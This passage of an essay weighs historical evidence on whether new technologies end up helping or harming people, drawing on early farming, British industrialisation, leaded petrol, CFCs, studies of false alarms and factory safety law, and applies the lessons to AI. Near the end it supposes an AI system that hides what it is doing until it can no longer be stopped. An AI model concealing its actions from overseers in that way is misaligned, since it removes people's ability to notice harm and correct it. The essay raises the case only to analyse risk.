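This is better evidence than a list of successful inventions because the costs include all the research that failed. But the method counts growth in measured income as the benefit, so the result can't be negative as long as income grows, whatever else happens. In *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2025), the economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that growth figures leave out environmental damage, and concludes that where this damage is large, estimates of past productivity growth are much too high. For example, the price of petrol did not include the harm from lead in the air. Measured income therefore misses both health benefits and health harms, and Jones and Summers correct only for the benefits.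 Their conclusion that the average return on research is very high is probably still right, since the benefits they estimate exceed the costs by a wide margin.

### How much of the gain was due to technology?

Historians of health have argued for decades about why deaths from infectious disease fell. In the 1970s, the physician Thomas McKeown pointed out that deaths from tuberculosis and several other infections in England had fallen steeply before doctors had effective drugs or vaccines against them. He gave most of the credit to better food. The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had overlooked local politics, and that towns had saved many lives by paying for clean water and sewers and by regulating housing.

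Jones and Summers accept that public health measures caused much of the increase in lifespan, but note that these measures applied earlier research, such as Louis Pasteur's germ theory of disease. They quote the economists David Cutler, Angus Deaton and Adriana Lleras-Muney, who concluded that "knowledge, science and technology are the keys" to explaining longer lives. That conclusion depends on counting knowledge as technology. An optimist who does so can credit technology with the benefits of sewers, but germ theory is a poor example of the kind of invention that people worry about.

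Even a single measure can be hard to assess. In 2005 Cutler and Grant Miller compared 13 American cities that had begun to filter and chlorinate their water at different dates, and concluded that clean water explained nearly half of the fall in the cities' death rates in the early 20th century. In 2022 Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees repeated the analysis with 25 cities and corrected data, and found that neither clean water nor the other public health measures they studied had contributed much to the fall. Both teams used the right kind of comparison and had unusually good records.

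Estimates for different causes can also overlap. A 2024 study led by the World Health Organization found that vaccines had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974 and accounted for 40% of the fall in infant mortality. In 2010 Emmanuela Gakidou and colleagues had attributed about half of the fall in deaths of children under five between 1970 and 2009 to better schooling for women. The two shares shouldn't be added, because the studies cover different ages and years, but their sum would be about 90% before counting antibiotics, clean water, food or income.

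Both studies could be right, because the effect of causes that work together can't be divided into separate shares. Suppose a vaccine saves 100 children in a district, but only because a clinic stocks it and mothers know to bring their children in. If the vaccine, the clinic or the mothers' knowledge were missing, all 100 would die, so the whole gain can be attributed to each of the three.

Differences between countries that have access to the same inventions are more informative. In Niger about 15% of children die before they are 15, while in several rich countries about 0.3% do. The World Health Organization says that proven, cheap measures and good health care could prevent most of the remaining deaths of young children. The technology exists, but countries differ in money, government and schooling. Poverty also depends on more than technology. The World Bank credits much of its decline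 to economic growth, especially in East and South Asia. China's growth took off after 1978, when its government began to let farmers sell for profit and companies trade abroad. Foreign technology made catch-up growth possible, but the change of policy explains its timing. Two decades earlier, under worse policies, the famine of the Great Leap Forward had sharply reduced Chinese life expectancy.

Danaher's view that inventions and institutions are both necessary fits this evidence well. Technology's good record over the past two centuries comes from societies that, with many delays, built clinics, taught children to read and passed safety laws. That record provides much less evidence about how a technology turns out when those things are missing or arrive too late.

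### Early farmers

A technology can be beneficial on average over centuries and still do harm at first. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on an online forum, argues that the two largest technological changes in history, farming and industry, harmed most of the people they first affected, though it grants that both eventually did great good. The post also lists writing, iron and electronics as possible further cases, but its author got that list by asking ChatGPT, partly with a question the author admits was leading. The argument therefore depends on farming and industry.

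People began to farm in the Middle East roughly 11,000 years ago. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a 1984 volume edited by Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos, compared the skeletons of foragers and early farmers in about 20 regions. In most regions, the farmers had more signs of infection and poor nutrition. This may be because they relied on a few starchy crops and lived close to their animals and to each other's waste.

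Height is another clue, since badly fed or often sick children grow into shorter adults. But genes also affect height, and the farmers who migrated into Europe had different ancestors from the foragers they met. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues studied both the bones and the DNA of 167 ancient Europeans. After allowing for genes, they found that early farmers were almost 4 centimetres shorter than the people who came before them.

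Some researchers doubt that skeletons can settle the matter. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues described what they called the osteological paradox. A disease takes time to mark a bone, so a marked skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive for years, while a weaker person died quickly and left clean bones. More damaged skeletons could therefore mean better health. The paradox is a problem for counts of damaged bones, but it is harder to see how it would explain the loss of height.

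The forum post's description of ten thousand years of greatly worsened health and lifespans goes beyond the evidence. About half of children died among both foragers and later farming peoples, which suggests that farming had little effect on child mortality. In Marciniak's sample, Europeans had also regained most of the lost height by the Iron Age, but this took several thousand years, too long for early farmers to benefit.

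Farming fed far more people per square kilometre, and without it there would have been no cities and no science. But skeletal remains suggest that life was probably somewhat worse for the individual early farmer. Whether a larger number of less healthy people is an improvement depends partly on whose welfare one counts.

### British industrialisation

Records from industrial Britain are much better, and historians have argued over them for more than a century. Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, lived in Manchester in the 1840s and described workers who stayed poor as factory owners grew rich. Allen named this period "Engels' pause" and estimated in a 2009 paper that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

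Other estimates differ. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found that British workers' real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein used a new cost-of-living index and found slower growth. After allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of moving to towns, he concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living had improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark later calculated a faster rise in real wages than Feinstein had. Much of the disagreement is about prices, since the same wage bought more if rent or bread became cheaper. None of these estimates shows a long collapse in wages, but if Allen or Feinstein is right, a worker who started in a mill in 1790 could easily have died before seeing much benefit.

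Health may have been worse than wages suggest. Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities fell to about 29 years in the 1830s, when the average for England and Wales was around 40. People were still moving into these cities, which had grown much faster than their water supplies and drains. Romola Davenport argued in 2020 that the rise in deaths was real but less severe, and that it mainly affected children aged one to four, in many kinds of places besides industrial towns. Scarlet fever had become more deadly at the time. If she is right, historians have blamed industry for some deaths that were caused by a change in the scarlet fever bacterium.

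Without the new machines, wages in industrial Britain might have fallen. The population of England roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and in earlier centuries growth like that had driven wages down because land was limited. Britain was also at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, which raised taxes and food prices. So the machines may have helped workers overall even when wages stayed flat, though the workers they replaced still lost out.

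The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, were among those workers. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts that the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. It adds that there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in a country with up to a million textile workers, and that many were skilled men defending a privileged trade. Most people got cheaper cloth. The forum post grants that industry was better for consumers than for the people directly involved, but still says the vast majority of those immediately affected were harmed. That can be true only if people who bought the cheaper cloth don't count as affected. The post also claims that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which is far too high. Engels, who had no reason to understate the number,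 cited a count of about 420,000 factory workers in 1839, in a country of more than 25 million people.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made the best-known recent case for the pessimistic reading in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if new machines create work for people as well as replacing them, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Early textile machines mostly replaced skilled workers. Railways and later industries created new kinds of jobs, and over the 19th century workers also won the right to form unions and, eventually, to vote. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that shared prosperity depends on the choices a society makes.

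This argument has several problems. If Lindert and Williamson or Clark are right, wages were rising well before most working men could vote. Allen does find a long pause in wage growth, but he attributes it mainly to a shortage of capital rather than to politics. He argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, so profits rose first, and wages followed once owners had reinvested enough of those profits. Critics of the book also doubt that a government could tell in advance which inventions will replace workers and which will help them.

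Acemoglu and Johnson seem right on a narrower point, that nothing guaranteed when workers would benefit. In both Allen's explanation and theirs, the first workers waited decades. The two explanations differ over whether better policy could have shortened the wait, and this can't be settled from the British record alone because Britain industrialised only once.

### Vaccines and sewers

Some technologies helped almost from the start. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and it protected the people who received it within weeks. Keeping sewage out of a town's drinking water removed one of the ways cholera spread that same summer. The forum post lists vaccines, sanitation and infection control as the main exceptions to its pattern, and refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles as likely ones.

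Its explanation is that these inventions act directly on something people want, such as not getting smallpox. A power loom or a system of writing changes who can produce goods or organize other people, so it first helps those in a position to use it. This seems broadly right. Vaccines had failures too, including batches of polio vaccine in 1955 that contained live virus and gave children polio. But those were manufacturing errors, and vaccines that worked as intended did not bring decades of hardship first.

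A technology can help at once only the people it reaches. The world did not eradicate smallpox until 1980, 184 years after Jenner's test, and the disease killed some 300 million people in the 20th century alone. A vaccine can take as long to help most people as industry took to raise wages. But people still waiting for a vaccine are no worse off than before, whereas a weaver can lose his livelihood to a loom.

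### Inventions that did great harm

The machine-made cigarette probably has the worst record of any consumer product. James Bonsack patented a machine in the 1880s that could roll as many cigarettes as dozens of workers, and smoking spread as prices fell. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the 20th century and still kills more than 7 million a year. Vaccines have prevented a comparable number of deaths, 154 million since 1974, but they saved many more years of life than tobacco took, because most of the people they saved were small children.

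Asbestos, a mineral fibre that resists fire, was used in buildings, ships and brakes. Breathing in the fibres can cause cancers that appear decades later. Many countries banned asbestos long ago, but the World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still causes more than 200,000 deaths a year.

Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, helped develop two technologies that proved harmful. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and several years later he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), intended as a safe gas for refrigerators. Doctors objected to leaded petrol within a few years, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about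 2.6 points per person. The United Nations Environment Programme has estimated that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

CFCs were harmless to breathe, but they broke down the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments acted in time to avoid most of the damage by signing a treaty in Montreal in 1987. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. This estimate gives some idea of the harm CFCs would have done if nobody had studied the upper atmosphere.

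Mokyr uses "bite-back", a term from the writer Edward Tenner, for the unintended effects of inventions that people use before they understand them. His largest example is fossil fuel, but artificial fertilizer may be the hardest to classify as either good or bad. By 2000 it supplied about half the nutrients in the world's crops, but it had also created dead zones in coastal waters. Anyone counting the inventions that turned out well has to decide how to classify it.

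Mokyr remains an optimist because people have usually found a fix for the harm new technologies cause, and he thinks technology is more likely than politics to solve today's problems. He says such fixes have worked "more often than not", but gives no count. He also admits that they are not automatic, since a polluter who doesn't bear the cost of the damage has no reason to pay for a fix, and that global damage is harder to repair than local damage because many governments have to agree. His own examples suggest that correction is common but often slow, as with leaded petrol, which lasted about a century.

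Optimists have a strong reply to a list like this. Life expectancy figures already include deaths from cigarettes, lead and asbestos, and life expectancy still more than doubled, so by that measure the benefits outweighed the harms. The reply doesn't cover damage that falls mainly in the future, as with climate change, or losses that leave people alive but worse off, as with lead's effect on children's intelligence. Still, a list of harmful inventions isn't enough to show that technology has done more harm than good over the long run.

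### How many cases does the record contain?

The average over two centuries is about as well established as anything in economic history. But estimating a probability for the next large technology also requires a number of separate cases, and the record contains far fewer of these than it appears to.

Life expectancy, child survival, poverty and income largely measure the same change. The 200 countries aren't 200 independent tests either, since most of them adopted the same vaccines, fertilizers and engines from abroad. By the forum post's own account, the sample of technologies that reorganized a whole society is very small. Farming and industry are the clearest examples, and electricity and computing together are perhaps a third. Two or three cases are too few for either optimists or pessimists to derive a precise base rate.

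A longer list of smaller inventions adds less evidence than the same number of independent cases would, because the inventions' fates were linked. If every pair among n cases has the same correlation c, the cases carry about as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent cases. For 100 inventions, that is about 9 independent cases if the correlation is 0.1 and about 2 if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is probably well above zero. Vaccines, sewers and safer surgery all drew on germ theory, and the same growing wealth paid for hospitals, schools and factory inspectors.

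A link of this kind can support optimism as well as weaken it. If earlier technologies turned out well because of the process of correction that Smith described, their record is some reason to expect good results from a new technology that leaves the process intact. The hundred earlier successes would provide little reassurance about a technology that damaged the process, because all of them relied on it.

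## How often have warnings about technology been wrong, and how often were they heeded?

People seldom fix a harm that nobody has pointed out, so warnings are part of the correction that made earlier technologies turn out well. Yet optimists often cite old warnings as proof that people panic easily. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a conference in December 2024 that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world. The blogger algon33 notes that LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. The argument is that people who feared those things were wrong, so people who fear AI are probably wrong too. Its strength depends on what people actually feared and how often such fears came true.

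### Trains, coffee, electricity and television

The best-known fear about railways, which LeCun repeated, is that passengers would not be able to breathe at high speed. Popular histories usually credit it to Dionysius Lardner, a science writer of the 1830s, but nobody seems to have found it in anything he wrote. In a German version of the story, a Bavarian medical board warned that fast travel would give passengers a brain disease. In 1994, the sociologist Bernward Joerges tried to trace that version to its source and could not find the board's report.

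Victorians did worry about railways, though mostly about other things. In 1862 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a long inquiry into how train travel, including its constant vibration, affected health. People also feared crashes, and lists of foolish fears leave out well-founded ones like this. In 1842 a train derailed and caught fire near Versailles, killing more than 50 people, many of whom could not get out because railway staff had locked the carriage doors.

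Charles II of England ordered coffee houses to close in December 1675 because he thought people used them to spread lies about his government. He withdrew the order within a fortnight. His fear of sedition had some basis. Coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, as algon33 argues, and Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café in July 1789, two days before the fall of the Bastille. Whether that was a harm depends on one's view of the monarchy.

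The fear of electricity was largely a fear of electrocution. In October 1889 a crowd in New York watched the lineman John Feeks die among overhead wires, and after the outcry the city began cutting down dangerous wires. The evidence on television is less clear. algon33 writes that TV and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which goes well beyond the evidence. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared American cities that got television at different times, and found in 2008 that children who had it before starting school did, if anything, slightly better on tests as teenagers. A later study of cable television in Norway found that it lowered young men's intelligence scores.

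People feared that trains, coffee, electric light and television would cause accidents, rebellion or bad habits, but no prominent scientist or engineer seems to have argued that any of them could kill everyone. So Guo's version of the argument is historically wrong, though the weaker claim that people often exaggerate the ordinary harms of a new technology could still be right.

### Earlier predictions of the end

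Some people have predicted the end of civilization, however, and Ben Landau-Taylor makes a better argument from their record in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He looked for popular fears of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution and the later 19th century, when trains and electric light changed daily life, and found none. The nearest thing was the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that industrial civilization would end when coal ran out. Popular fear of an apocalypse began after the First World War. Since then people have expected bombing, radiation, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming to end civilization, but it has survived.

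This history also counts against Guo, because if two or three generations lived through the first railways and factories without predicting doom, such predictions aren't an automatic response to new machines. But it gives optimists a list of failed predictions of catastrophe, which is the relevant outcome. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, that war killed around 7% of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War had killed with pikes and muskets. The biologist Paul Ehrlich was also wrong when he predicted in 1968 that there would be mass starvation within the 1970s. Mueller adds the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war.

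Other warnings on the list haven't failed in the same way. Morgenthau was wrong that the war was coming, but nobody has tested what such a war would do. Landau-Taylor argues that fears of nuclear winter are exaggerated, citing the oil fires of 1991 and the Canadian wildfires of 2017, whose smoke did not behave as the models had predicted. That is relevant evidence, but we can't learn what a nuclear war would do to the climate from the fact that none has happened. Nobody has built the self-replicating "grey goo" that some writers feared in the early 2000s either, so its dangers also remain untested.

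Landau-Taylor says that industry was able to solve the pollution problem through its normal operation, but adds that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. If a prediction of ruin helped to bring in those laws, it shouldn't count simply as a mistake. The list's unbroken run of failures also means less than it seems to, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction. Landau-Taylor thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, while remembering that stories of doom have a large audience.

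### The trouble with lists of foolish fears

In his debate over AI, LeCun recommended a website that collects old newspaper clippings of mistaken predictions about technology. A reader can't learn from such a collection how often warnings were wrong, because it leaves out the ones that were sound. Suppose newspapers once printed 100 warnings. Whether 40 or 95 of them were mistaken, every clipping in the collection would be of a mistaken warning.

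The survivorship objection is that people remember the warnings that proved wrong better than the ones that proved right. Trains and television are still in use, and their critics now look silly. When a warning was sound, people often stopped using the technology or changed it, and most of them have since forgotten it. Few people today think about hydrogen airships, or about thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A list of only the technologies that people kept is a fair guide to AI only if AI also turns out to be safe, which is the point in dispute.

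Optimists can reply that even the fears that came true were usually exaggerated. algon33, who thinks the worriers were right more often than people assume, concedes this. Machines put textile workers out of work and writing weakened the habit of memorizing long poems, but neither did as much damage as feared, and the benefits outweighed the harm. So a sensible person might expect the next feared harm to be real but smaller than predicted.

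Readers can reasonably discount the size of a predicted harm when the harm comes in degrees. If someone predicts 10,000 deaths from a new kind of vehicle, a reader can guess 2,000. A permanent loss of control to AI has no obvious smaller version, so a reader would have to discount its probability instead. Doing that properly requires knowing how often warnings of serious harm prove sound, based on a sample that wasn't selected for entertainment.

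### Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases

Researchers in environmental health have made the most thorough attempt to check alleged false alarms. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators acted against a danger that was not real. Hansen and Tickner later reported the verdict on each case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report.

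Hansen and Tickner called a case a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. First, regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Hansen and Tickner judged the evidence using reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Where there were none, they used national reviews, and if there were none of those either, scientific journals.

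| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American law required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats doesn't operate in people. In 1968, American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after studies found fewer surviving offspring among animals fed irradiated food, and they approved no further uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. The US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted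 in 1971 because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to be as bad as in 1970, but the disease was much milder.

The fourth was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, one died, and the virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government suspended the programme after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

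Even so, Ford was not clearly wrong to act. Direct spending and the resulting lawsuits cost roughly $224 million. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion, not counting the value of the 103,000 lives lost. A vaccine that could prevent all of such a loss was worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above 3 to 6%. If it could prevent half, the threshold was 6 to 12%. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was unreasonable given what people knew then, though they criticize officials for dismissing the cheaper option of stockpiling the vaccine until the disease reappeared.

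Only two of these four false alarms, those over saccharin and irradiation, are relevant to warnings about technology, because flu and corn blight are natural hazards.

### Cox's objection

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) praises the idea of the study but rejects its criteria, which he thinks made it too easy for a case to count as a real risk. Regulators often assume the worst when they estimate a danger, for instance by supposing that children will eat a certain amount of contaminated soil. Cox says the researchers treated such assumptions as facts and statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as proof of causation. Criteria like these could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

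The list gives him some support. It classes the 1998 contamination scare over Sydney's water supply as a real risk, although health authorities recorded no rise in illness. It is also much harder to show that a warning was a false alarm than to leave it undecided, because proving that something is harmless takes years. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". At least one undecided case has since moved towards a false alarm, as a review commissioned by the WHO concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. Other cases have become more complicated. Some breast implants turned out to cause a rare lymphoma, though the original lawsuits were about other diseases.

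Even so, the objection doesn't make the critics' original list reliable. It included acid rain, asbestos in schools, second-hand smoke and the ozone layer as false alarms, and few scientists would now agree. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published all 88 verdicts so that others could try.

The false-alarm rate from the same table depends on how one counts. Four false alarms in 88 cases is about 5%, while four in the 32 cases with a clear verdict of real or false is 12.5%. Counting all 60 cases without proof of harm as false alarms raises the rate to 68%.

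### Why neither side can use that figure

A more basic problem with all of these percentages is that the researchers began with cases that somebody had already called false alarms. Suppose a lawyer looks into 88 prisoners who say they are innocent and finds that four of them are. The lawyer has learned that prisoners' claims of innocence are often untrue, but not what share of all prisoners are innocent or how often courts let guilty people go.

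Most of the 88 cases came from a few writers who thought regulation excessive. One source appears to be the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which, as its title indicates, selected scares it considered unfounded. Hansen and Tickner therefore tested these critics' judgment and found it poor. They also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their sample can't show this, because there may be many needless rules that no critic has noticed, especially as people tend to stop studying a product once it is off the market.

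The definition counts only purely imaginary dangers, so it also leaves out harmful overreactions to dangers that were partly real. Collier and Crawford agree that the United States overregulated nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner do not count the fear of nuclear power as a false alarm because reactors can have serious accidents, produce waste and cost a great deal, and they add that the United States never formally banned new plants. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but optimists would answer that safety rules were one reason reactors cost so much. Even if the fear was partly justified, the response would have done more harm than good if utilities burned coal instead.

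Missed warnings are just as hard to count. An earlier volume from the European Environment Agency described many sound warnings that nobody acted on in time, but its editors had chosen the cases for that reason. They asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators might miss real dangers more often than they raise false alarms because agencies need strong evidence before they can act, lawsuits slow them down, and companies have sometimes paid experts to cast doubt on evidence of harm.

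If that is right, regulators could raise few false alarms because they seldom act early. An agency that waited for certainty would never restrict a safe product, but it would be late to restrict every dangerous one. A low rate of false alarms among regulators would be no reason to trust the next warning from an activist or a scientist, because most such warnings never lead to regulation.

### Mazur's 31 warnings

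A fairer sample would start with warnings and then check which were sound. In 1977 Edward Lawless published case histories of public controversies over technology. The sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 of them a generation later, when more evidence had accumulated. The cases date from 1948 to 1971. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, X-rays and oral contraceptives among them.

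In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings Lawless collected valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 60%, even if Lawless had chosen them at random. He chose public controversies, so the sample leaves out warnings that nobody noticed, whether right or wrong. The warnings also concerned health, mainly in one country, and none was about the end of humanity. Still, the sample is a better guide than anecdotes about early fears of trains, and it does not support the idea that warnings are nearly always wrong.

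Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was sound. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners. They also appeared more often on their own than when the news was already full of health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. These signs are unreliable in single cases. Rachel Carson was a writer with no post at a scientific institution when she warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring*, and her readers had recently lived through a false alarm over cranberries and a true one over thalidomide.

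Warnings about AI have mixed results on these tests. Some come from leading university researchers, but the claim that AI could take over is more an argument about future systems than a laboratory finding. It also follows decades of predictions of doom.

No general dataset of past warnings about technology seems to exist, so anyone who says that such warnings are usually wrong, or usually right, is guessing. A useful dataset would record, for both sound and mistaken warnings, what the people giving the warning predicted, how much harm they expected, whether they had helped build the technology, and what anyone did in response.

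### The ozone layer

A warning can be sound even if the harm never happens, because people may have prevented it. The destruction of the ozone layer was one of the 88 alleged false alarms, taken from a 1994 book. By 1994, governments had spent seven years cutting the chemicals responsible.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, the gases Midgley had helped to develop, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they can drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, so the prediction rested on theory.

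Some governments acted on the warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but companies kept using the gases in refrigerators, foams and solvents. Estimates of the damage fell substantially as chemists refined their models, and in 1984 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at 2 to 4%. A reasonable observer could then have concluded that the warning was mostly a false alarm.

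In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Models of ozone loss had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which make chlorine far more destructive over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors.

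After that, governments moved quickly. The Montreal treaty committed them to halve production of the main CFCs within about a decade, and in 1990 they agreed to end it altogether. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes became practical once the treaty guaranteed a market for them. The ozone layer is now recovering, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close in the 2060s, about 90 years after the first warning.

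Optimists can fairly claim this as a success, but it involved some luck. British scientists had been measuring ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, when nobody expected to find a hole. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if manufacturers had based their gases on bromine instead, the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere, and in every season, by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

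Prevention doesn't explain every predicted disaster that didn't happen. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so part of the spending was probably unnecessary, although many people credit the work with preventing a disaster. To judge whether precautions prevented a disaster, one has to look at what happened to people who ignored the warning.

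### Factories and cars

No one needed a theory to predict that factory work was dangerous. In 1907 the journalist William Hard reported that 46 men had died in a year at one steelworks in Chicago. The lawyer Crystal Eastman then investigated a year's 526 workplace deaths in the county around Pittsburgh, and found that many of the families had received $100 or less.

Under the law of the time, the family of a worker killed on the job had to sue and show that the employer was at fault. Courts usually rejected the claim if the worker or a colleague had been careless, or if the worker had known that the job was dangerous. Accidents therefore cost owners little. Between 1911 and 1920, most American states began requiring employers to pay a set amount for an injury, whoever was to blame. Insurers charged dangerous factories more, so owners could lower their premiums by fitting guards to their machines.

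The results were good overall but uneven. The economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell in states that changed their laws. Price Fishback, another economist, found that deaths in coal mines rose. Miners worked alone underground, where no manager could watch them, and may have taken more risks once they knew their families would receive money.

Cars followed a similar course over a longer period. The US death rate from motor accidents per mile driven is now 7% of the 1923 rate, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021). Safety glass, seat belts, air bags and better roads helped. But legislators had to make many of these measures compulsory, and campaigners first had to persuade the public to accept them.

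### Safety as part of progress

In *Draft for comment*, an essay he later revised and published, Crawford uses the factory laws to argue that safety is part of progress, not its opposite. He considers a medicine that has passed careful trials a better product than an untested one, even though the trials delay it. He praises American aviation regulators for encouraging pilots to report their own mistakes and punishing them less if they do. He also notes that factory workers themselves often refused to wear goggles and hard hats because they found them inconvenient.

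After readers commented on the draft, Crawford began to call safety a "dimension" of progress instead of a part, and added a discussion of trade-offs. The new word is better, because a product can gain on one dimension and lose on another. One reader complained that American drug regulators had made people less safe by delaying Covid vaccines. If so, a rule meant to protect people can also harm them.

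Crawford wants developers to foresee more dangers, but he admits that foresight has limits. At first, nobody guessed that X-rays could be dangerous, because people can't see or feel them. People also ignore good predictions. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned early on that bacteria could become resistant to antibiotics, and doctors overprescribed them anyway. Crawford offers a better model in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused certain genetic experiments worked out safety rules before resuming them. He accepts bans on research if they are narrow or temporary.

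Like Deutsch, he thinks that general wealth and knowledge protect people even from unforeseen dangers. The ozone story partly supports this, since only a rich society keeps a research station in Antarctica, though a rich society also made the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer.

### When correction works

These histories support a conditional claim, which is that technology turns out well when its harm is visible, recoverable and acted on. All three conditions come down to a race against time. Let d be the time that people take to notice a harm and find its cause, a the time they then take to act, and p the time before the damage becomes permanent. They can correct it if

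d + a < p.

People recognised the danger of factory machines quickly because everyone could see a man caught in one, but decades passed before the law changed. Those deaths were permanent, but society had effectively unlimited time to recover. With cigarettes and leaded petrol, people were slow both to detect the harm and to act on it. The damage was enormous, but it did not stop later generations from putting it right. With CFCs, Molina and Rowland shortened the delay in detection by predicting the harm before anyone had measured it.

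The claim would be empty if "acted on" only meant that people had solved the problem. It has content because people usually did act in the end, even when they had to overcome powerful industries. Mokyr observes this too, but people can understand a harm for 80 years and still do too little about it, as they have with antibiotic resistance.

The formula is more useful for predicting the effects of AI than the share of past warnings that proved false. Many of AI's likely harms, such as fraud, faulty medical advice or lost jobs, fit the pattern of factories and cars. People will notice them, argue about them and probably reduce them, so the historical record is a reason for some confidence about these harms. An existential catastrophe does not fit this pattern because it is permanent by definition. If an AI system concealed what it was doing until it could no longer be stopped, p would run out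 before people had noticed.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun thinks history is reassuring even about the largest dangers. He told the Canadian news site The Hub (2023) that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines safe. Asked about people who might use AI to do great harm, he said that societies had had "countermeasures for such bad actors since day one", and that the good people were more numerous, better funded, and would have more powerful AI.

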